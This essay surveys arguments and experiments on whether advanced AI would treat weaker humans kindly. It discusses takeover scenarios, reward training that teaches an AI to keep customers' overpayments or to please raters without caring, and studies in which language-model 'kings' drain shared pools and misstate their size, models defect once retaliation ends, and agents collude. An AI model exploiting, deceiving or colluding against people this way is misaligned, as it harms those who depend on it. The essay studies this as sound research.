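It does have to decide what belongs to her. Carlsmith admits that this is hard, and asks, for instance, whether wild animals have rights to their territory. An AI might respect every title deed on Earth and still build solar collectors in space that left the planet dark, because nobody owned the sunlight before it reached Earth. People whose boundaries were respected could also starve if they had nothing to sell.

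The strong agent must also value boundaries for their own sake. Hume's powerless creatures kept their possessions only with the permission of the strong, and Carlsmith writes that in Yudkowsky's picture only force or ethics can make an agent respect a boundary. Carlsmith doesn't claim that many kinds of mind would develop such an ethic. His essay is mainly about how humans should treat others, including AI systems with different values.

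In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that a rule about one's own actions can tolerate more error than a goal for the whole future. A system can recognise nearly all ordinary pictures of cats even if its idea of a cat is slightly odd. If someone asked it to produce the most catlike thing possible, the oddness might dominate the result. Similarly, an AI with a strange concept of honesty might still refuse to lie in every case that matters. A somewhat strange rule against killing or robbing people might protect them, while a somewhat strange plan to give them ideal lives might not. But if the rule blocks something the AI badly wants, the AI may find a harmful action that the rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith thinks this danger grows with the number of ways the AI could take over.

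### Is human kindness a fluke?

Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would care about people even slightly, because he thinks human kindness depended on a long series of accidents. As Christiano summarises his view, these include the following:

- People needed to trade favours, but weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship.
- They were usually allied with whoever lived nearby.
- They understood each other by means of empathy.
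- For accidental reasons, they came to believe in religions and in objective moral truths.
- Evolution didn't go on shaping them for long after they became clever.

In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky might give aliens a 5% chance of being nice and AI systems a chance close to zero.

Christiano thinks the length of the list counts against this conclusion. Humans might well be an extreme case if their kindness had a single unusual cause, but if ten different accidents each made people somewhat kinder, other species would probably have accidents of their own. Suppose each of ten accidents has an even chance of happening to a species, and any two are enough to make it slightly kind. About 99% of species would then be slightly kind, compared with fewer than one in a thousand if all ten were needed. So the list supports Christiano if the causes add up, and Yudkowsky if they have to occur together.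 Christiano says they look like separate contributions, and that nobody has explained why humans should have had a set that made them unusually kind.

This reasoning seems to me stronger for aliens than for AI. An AI might lack most of the causes at once, because its ancestors never lived in small groups of relatives and neighbours. Christiano answers that one could make a similar list for AI. Developers train AI systems on the words of people known to be kind, reward them for being kind to users, and expect them to at least appear kind.

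A further objection is that humans naturally ask whether others share the traits that humans happen to have, so the presence of such a trait in humans is weak evidence that other minds have it. Somebody who predicted that AIs would enjoy art because humans do would be making this mistake. Christiano thinks kindness is different because any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, has reason to wonder whether the AI will be kind. On this view, humans are a fair sample of such species, though a sample of one.

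In an earlier essay, Soares gave four reasons to expect a different result from AI. One is that kindness isn't the only way to win allies. An agent can also build a record of honesty, make its thinking easy to inspect, or merge with its partners. AIs may be better at all three than our ancestors were.

The details of human kindness also matter, including how long people stay patient, which kinds of cheating anger them, and how much of another person's aims they adopt as their own. A mind that differed in these details might be friendly in most situations but turn on people in one that nobody thought to test. Soares notes that power corrupts humans, and that a different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a different way.

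His third reason concerns empathy. People may understand others with the same parts of the brain they use to understand themselves, so imagining somebody else's pain could easily cause them a little pain too. An AI that had no feelings like ours, or that modelled humans and itself separately, could predict human suffering without being pained by it.

Finally, an AI might change its motives when it notices conflicts between them. Suppose it is kind to a person smiling into its camera but indifferent to people it can't see. It could resolve the conflict by extending its kindness to everyone or by no longer being kind to anyone. Soares thinks small differences in how a mind reflects could determine which it does. His human example is someone who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops because of that doubt.

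That example can also support Christiano, because in it a weak motive overcomes a stronger one. If reflection can strengthen a small doubt about sneering, it might also strengthen a small concern for the weak. Soares's reasons make an AI less likely to have the human version of kindness, but they don't show that every other version would be useless to people.

### Training that continues

Christiano found one of the arguments against AI kindness compelling. Evolution shaped human motives mostly while our ancestors were not smart enough to work out exactly when kindness didn't benefit them. If selection had stayed as strong after people became smarter, they would eventually have become less kind. Developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so it could become less kind in this way.

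Suppose developers train an AI to run a simulated shop and reward it for profit. In one episode out of a hundred, a confused customer overpays and will never notice. At first the AI can't tell him from a customer who will notice and take her business elsewhere, so returning every overpayment earns the most. Once it learns to tell them apart, it earns more by keeping the confused customer's money, and every such episode pushes it a little further towards keeping it.

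Christiano thinks the argument works only if kindness is a disadvantage during training. He agrees that an AI trained long enough on cases where kindness was a serious handicap would stop being kind. But if the people rating its answers prefer considerate ones, more training will make it behave more considerately. A concern for the weak that used only a trillionth of the AI's resources might never lower its score.

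Rewarding considerate behaviour doesn't guarantee a considerate motive, though. An AI clever enough to know what its raters want can earn the same reward just by pleasing them. One reader told Christiano that he had made kindness in aliens seem more likely. The reader still expected AI systems to understand kindness without valuing it, at least until the systems were strong enough to take over.

### Does learning from human text change the odds?

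Developers train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, most of it by humans, before they reward it for particular behaviour. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his essay in late 2025, thinks this makes humanlike motives more likely. A model learns early on what words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, so those concepts are available when later training shapes its motives. A model needs the concept of honesty before it can come to care about honesty, though having the concept doesn't guarantee that it will.

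Yudkowsky and Soares remained much more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". In another part, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they say the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty.

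In 2025, the host of the podcast *Clearer Thinking* asked Soares why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope. Soares compared AI training with human evolution, which favoured people who had more children, yet people invented contraception once they could. Similarly, an AI could behave helpfully during training because of a motive that leads it to do something very different once it has new options.

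Carlsmith's partial answer is that evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes, whereas a language model does have a concept of helping people. He adds that researchers who treat a chatbot's bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence of danger should also count the many cases in which chatbots behave well. But he finds it plausible that the motives behind the good behaviour are quite alien, and thinks relying on them in a system cleverer than humans would be extremely dangerous.

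Human text also records a great deal of cruelty. A participant in a later discussion pointed out that people range from the Buddha to Stalin, and that a model trained to imitate all of them could imitate either. Further training can steer a model towards one part of this range. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained language models on documents that associated a helpful AI assistant with compassion towards animals. It reports that the models also became more compassionate towards humans and unfamiliar kinds of beings, although neither appeared in the documents. This suggests that a model can learn a fairly general concern for others from text. But these models had no power over anyone, and the tests measured only what they wrote.

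Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks we can learn little about superintelligence from chatbots. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that without new techniques, an artificial superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died. He believes that language models get most of their abilities from imitating people, and that the systems that eventually surpass humans will work more like a brain, learning and planning in pursuit of rewards. In an interview published by Shapira, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"* (2026), he again argues that the friendliness of present systems doesn't guarantee that the next generation will be friendly.

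A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that developers already train language models more and more by reward. The commenter argues that if such systems become superintelligent, they may pursue their goals efficiently but keep the humanlike goals they first learned by imitating people. Byrnes doesn't expect that route to lead to superintelligence. Their disagreement is partly about engineering, and progress in AI could settle that part. But even if this route does lead to superintelligence, nobody knows how much training by reward a humanlike concern would survive, especially if the rewards came from tasks like running the shop.

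*What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* (Rafizadeh, 2026) reports a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it values people as a mother values a child who is much less capable than she is. Rafizadeh hopes that very high intelligence may favour kindness even without such instincts, and says the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. But those people started with human feelings. Evolution gave mothers their concern for their babies, so developers would have to find another way to give it to an AI, and to check that it had worked.

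## How do present AI systems treat partners and subordinates?

Language models don't rule over anybody yet, but researchers can give them power over each other in a game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment that economists had run on people. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120, and each copy may take up to $30 a month. Whatever they leave doubles, up to a limit of $120, so the pool recovers fully as long as they take no more than $60 in total. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. A game lasts at most 12 months.

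Each agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool. If one agent takes an extra $12, it earns $4 more, but every agent's share of the pool falls by $3, so the taker gains $1 and each of the others loses $3.

Three further versions give one agent more power than the rest:

- **Boss.** The boss moves last, after seeing what the three workers took, but has the same $30 limit.
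- **King.** The king moves last and may take everything the three peasants left.
- **King who can lie.** The king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the announcement need not be true.

Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table compares the spread of earnings among the four agents in each version with the spread in the version where all are equal. It gives results for the six models in the main study and for all eleven.

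| Version | Games that lasted 12 months | Fall in equality, six models | Fall in equality, eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 52 of 55 | – | – |
| Boss | 36 of 55 | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| King | 15 of 55 | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| King who can lie | 7 of 55 | 20.5% | 28.6% |

(Borah also gives 10.2% for the king with six models, but 11.0% fits the individual results better.)

In the harshest version, the king's average take among the six main models ranged from 20.5% of what the peasants had left (OpenAI's o3) to 95.5% (OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini). Three of the five models outside the main six took all of it in the first month. Kings from the main six misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 months, usually by understating it, which gave the peasants a reason to take less. But the kings' instructions allowed the announcement to be false, which came close to encouraging them to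 misstate it.

The word "king" might also have encouraged greed, since many stories feature greedy kings, so Borah reran the king version with neutral labels such as "Agent D". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved much as before.

### Greed that doesn't pay

A selfish king has good reason to leave money in the shared pool, like a bandit who settles down and collects taxes. Suppose the peasants take $12 each, which leaves $84. If the king takes it all, he earns $28 that month and nothing afterwards, because the pool is empty. If he takes $24, the remaining $60 doubles to $120. He earns $23 that month, $8 from what he took and $15 from his share of the rest, and can do the same the next month. If he takes $24 for eleven months and everything in the twelfth, he earns $281 in total.

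So the kings that emptied the pool at once acted against their own interests. They apparently had the reasoning ability to avoid this. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, and all six main models scored at least 92% on questions about whether to take the most now or earn more over several months. Yet as king, GPT-4o-mini took an average of $72.60 in the first month. Human kings in the original experiment averaged $18.16, even though they played only once and had no later earnings to protect.

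Limiting what the strong agent could take made the pool last much longer with some models. With GPT-5, it lasted all 12 months under a boss but fewer than four under a king.

GPT-4o's kings were more restrained, and in the version without lying their pool lasted 12 months in every run. They took about $15 a month for most of the game and about $75 in the last month. One king wrote that because this was the final month, it no longer had to consider sustainability and its goal was to maximise its payoff. Borah's instructions explained the payoffs but didn't tell the kings to maximise them.

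The last month is this game's closest test of kindness to the weak, because the peasants can no longer help or harm the king. By taking $75 instead of $15, the king gained $5 and each of the three peasants lost $15. A king who valued a peasant's dollar at more than a ninth of his own would have taken only $15. GPT-4o therefore seems to have held back earlier because doing so served its own interests.

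None of the models that Borah tested, such as GPT-4o from 2024, is still among the most capable. The newer experiments below include some stronger models, but they mostly involve partners with equal power, and their newest models date from early 2026.

### Reputation among copies

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether reputation could sustain cooperation among models. Twelve copies of a model started with 10 units each. In each round, half of them could give units to a partner, who received twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how much their partner had given in the previous round, and how generous the recipient of that gift had been before. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

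Average wealth grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it declined with GPT-4o. Even Claude agents came to cooperate in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold of early giving above which cooperation develops, but the pattern fits a game that, like the stag hunt, has both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium.

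In another version, donors could spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of their partner's units. Claude's agents almost never did this, yet their societies became richer. Gemini's agents punished their partners in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

### Do models that reason cooperate less?

Many newer models reason at length before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) both linked this reasoning to less cooperation. According to Borah's summary of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, players could contribute to a common pot and pay to punish those who didn't. Reasoning models contributed less and were more likely to avoid paying for punishment, which left the models and their groups worse off.

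*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each player gains by not cooperating. In one-off games, all the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first, so reasoning alone does not explain their defection. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, in about half of its choices in three of the four games.

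These models had instructions to maximise their own points, which in a one-off prisoner's dilemma means defecting. The result therefore shows that newer models follow such an instruction more competently, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a partner without it.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that cooperation could serve a selfish player's interests. In one version, the same partners had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. In another, players changed partners but could see each other's records. A third let players hand their decision to a mediator, which could, for instance, cooperate on their behalf only if everyone else had also used the mediator. A fourth allowed contracts between players.

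A contract can remove the dilemma. In one prisoner's dilemma, two honest players get 2 each, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets an honest player gets 3 and leaves him with 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who cheats an honest partner pays him 2. A player with an honest partner then gets 2 for being honest and 1 for cheating. A player with a cheating partner gets the same amounts, so honesty is better whatever the partner does.

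In the table, 0% is what the group would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what it would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column shows simulated results as users switch to whichever models score best.

| Rules | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner again | 59% | 99% |
| New partners with records | 32% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
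| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

When the records also included how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, the figure fell from 32% to 23%. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no record, and reputation can't sustain cooperation unless a good record earns better treatment.

The last column gives some support to Millidge's view that competition can favour cooperation, but competition favoured cooperation only when the rules let partners retaliate, use a mediator or sign contracts. In the one-off games, competition drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model.

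### Large differences between companies

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that some recent models cooperate a great deal. The study tested 25 models in 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the length in advance. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

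A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, generation or reasoning ability. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. These results don't fit a simple rule that more capable models cooperate less.

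The overall cooperation rates aren't strictly comparable, because the strongest models played only against fixed programs, once in each combination, while the smaller models also played each other. But the models already differed in the first round, before opponents could influence them. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds, and GPT-5 Nano in fewer than 3%.

As in Borah's game, the last round is more informative about motive than earlier rounds. Affonso reports that people cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds in comparable games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth. *M3-BENCH* (2026) describes a similar agent that mostly cooperated for eight rounds and became more exploitative in the last two. Its written reasons shifted from building trust to the lack of future retaliation.

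Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds. Some of the decline from the first round may be due to opponents having already defected, since the model rarely cooperated right after a defection. Affonso suggests that training may have led the model to pursue cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that the model may simply not take into account that defection in the last round can't be punished. Habit could also explain the result.

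Instructions can change a model's behaviour too. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that models wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma when told to take different attitudes. Two neutral strategies by the same model cooperated with each other 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, while two aggressive ones cooperated 0% to 41% of the time. A company could probably get a ruthless negotiator from a model that cooperates by default.

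AI systems that treat their partners well do not necessarily treat others well. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported on AI agents that had worked together against an outside party.

### Playing for points

The payoffs in these games were numbers in a prompt, and no model could spend its winnings or suffer from a loss. A model that took all $120 from the peasants may therefore have treated the game as a puzzle or as a story about a king. It might behave more considerately if it believed that real people would be hurt, or less considerately if the money would serve a goal of its own.

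Models' training text also includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recognise the game and repeat a textbook answer instead of acting on a general attitude to partners. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in that game and suspect that familiarity was one reason. Vallinder and Hughes warn that familiarity may also affect their results, since some games may be more common in one model's training data than in another's. Affonso changed the names of the options, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs.

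The models' written reasons are weak evidence as well. GPT-4o's explanation for taking more in the final month is convincing mainly because its behaviour changed at the same time. A model can write about fairness because people approve of such answers.

The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the models had real power over people. They all ran on computers that people owned and could switch off, and none could have kept itself running without human work. Even Borah's kings controlled only a pool of imaginary money. The peasants produced nothing and the king couldn't get rid of them, so the game can't test what an AI would do if it could replace people and use their land and energy itself. GPT-4o's behavior in the final month is a bad sign about how one model treats the powerless. Claude's behavior in the final rounds is not very reassuring either, because its partners had been able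 to retaliate until then.

### Training for a world that doesn't react

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of building AI leaves out what cooperation needs. They call this approach "solipsistic" because developers act as if the rest of the world won't react to the system. Developers train a model on existing text, reward it using a fixed scoring system, and measure its progress on tests that don't respond to it.

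In one hypothetical case, three AI booking services compete for restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make false bookings so that its own users can always get a seat. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and other programs raise prices because demand looks high. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables in fully booked restaurants stay empty, even though each service did what its makers asked.

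The general argument has four steps:

1. When people put an AI system to use, other people, institutions and AI systems change their behaviour in response.
2. These changes spoil the patterns the system learned to exploit, and they come faster the harder it exploits them.
3. The outcome then depends on which of several equilibria everyone settles into, and some are much worse than others.
4. Training against a world that doesn't react gives a system no practice in reaching a good equilibrium with others.

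Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which is broader than giving something up for a joint benefit. Their claim is therefore compatible with a superintelligence that has no hostile goals and does every task well, but still makes life worse for the people around it.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict how everyone will respond, because no past data describe a world that already contains such a system, people change their behaviour when they know something is predicting it, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to work through. They add that even perfect predictions wouldn't make its decisions legitimate. People who have no say in an arrangement tend to resist it or withdraw from it.

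Another reply is that users and regulators will abandon uncooperative systems. Trivedi and colleagues accept that competition can produce cooperation, but only if partners meet repeatedly, can identify and punish cheats, and have time to react before the damage is serious. But AI agents can act anonymously, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind another company. Competition can also teach agents to cooperate with each other against everyone else. In simulated markets, pricing agents based on language models have learned to keep prices high without being told to collude.

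The argument seems strongest for AI systems whose neighbours can still resist them. Exploitation undermines itself only if the victims can respond in ways that affect the exploiter, and Hume's powerless creatures couldn't. A singleton could exploit people indefinitely and its methods would keep working.

Trivedi and colleagues want tests for this problem in which the other players learn from the system's behaviour and adjust their strategies. Researchers would have to specify how those players learn, how far each tries to model the others, and which kind of equilibrium they are testing for. They would also need scores they could compare across different groups of players. Trivedi and colleagues think no existing test meets all these requirements.

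A more direct test of Trivedi and colleagues' thesis would compare two systems of similar ability, one trained against fixed opponents and the other among partners that kept adapting. Researchers would then put each system in a group of new partners and let all of them keep learning. If the thesis is right, the system trained against fixed opponents should do well at first, then make outcomes worse for its whole group as the partners adjust. If both groups did equally well, training among adaptive partners would matter less than Trivedi and colleagues think.
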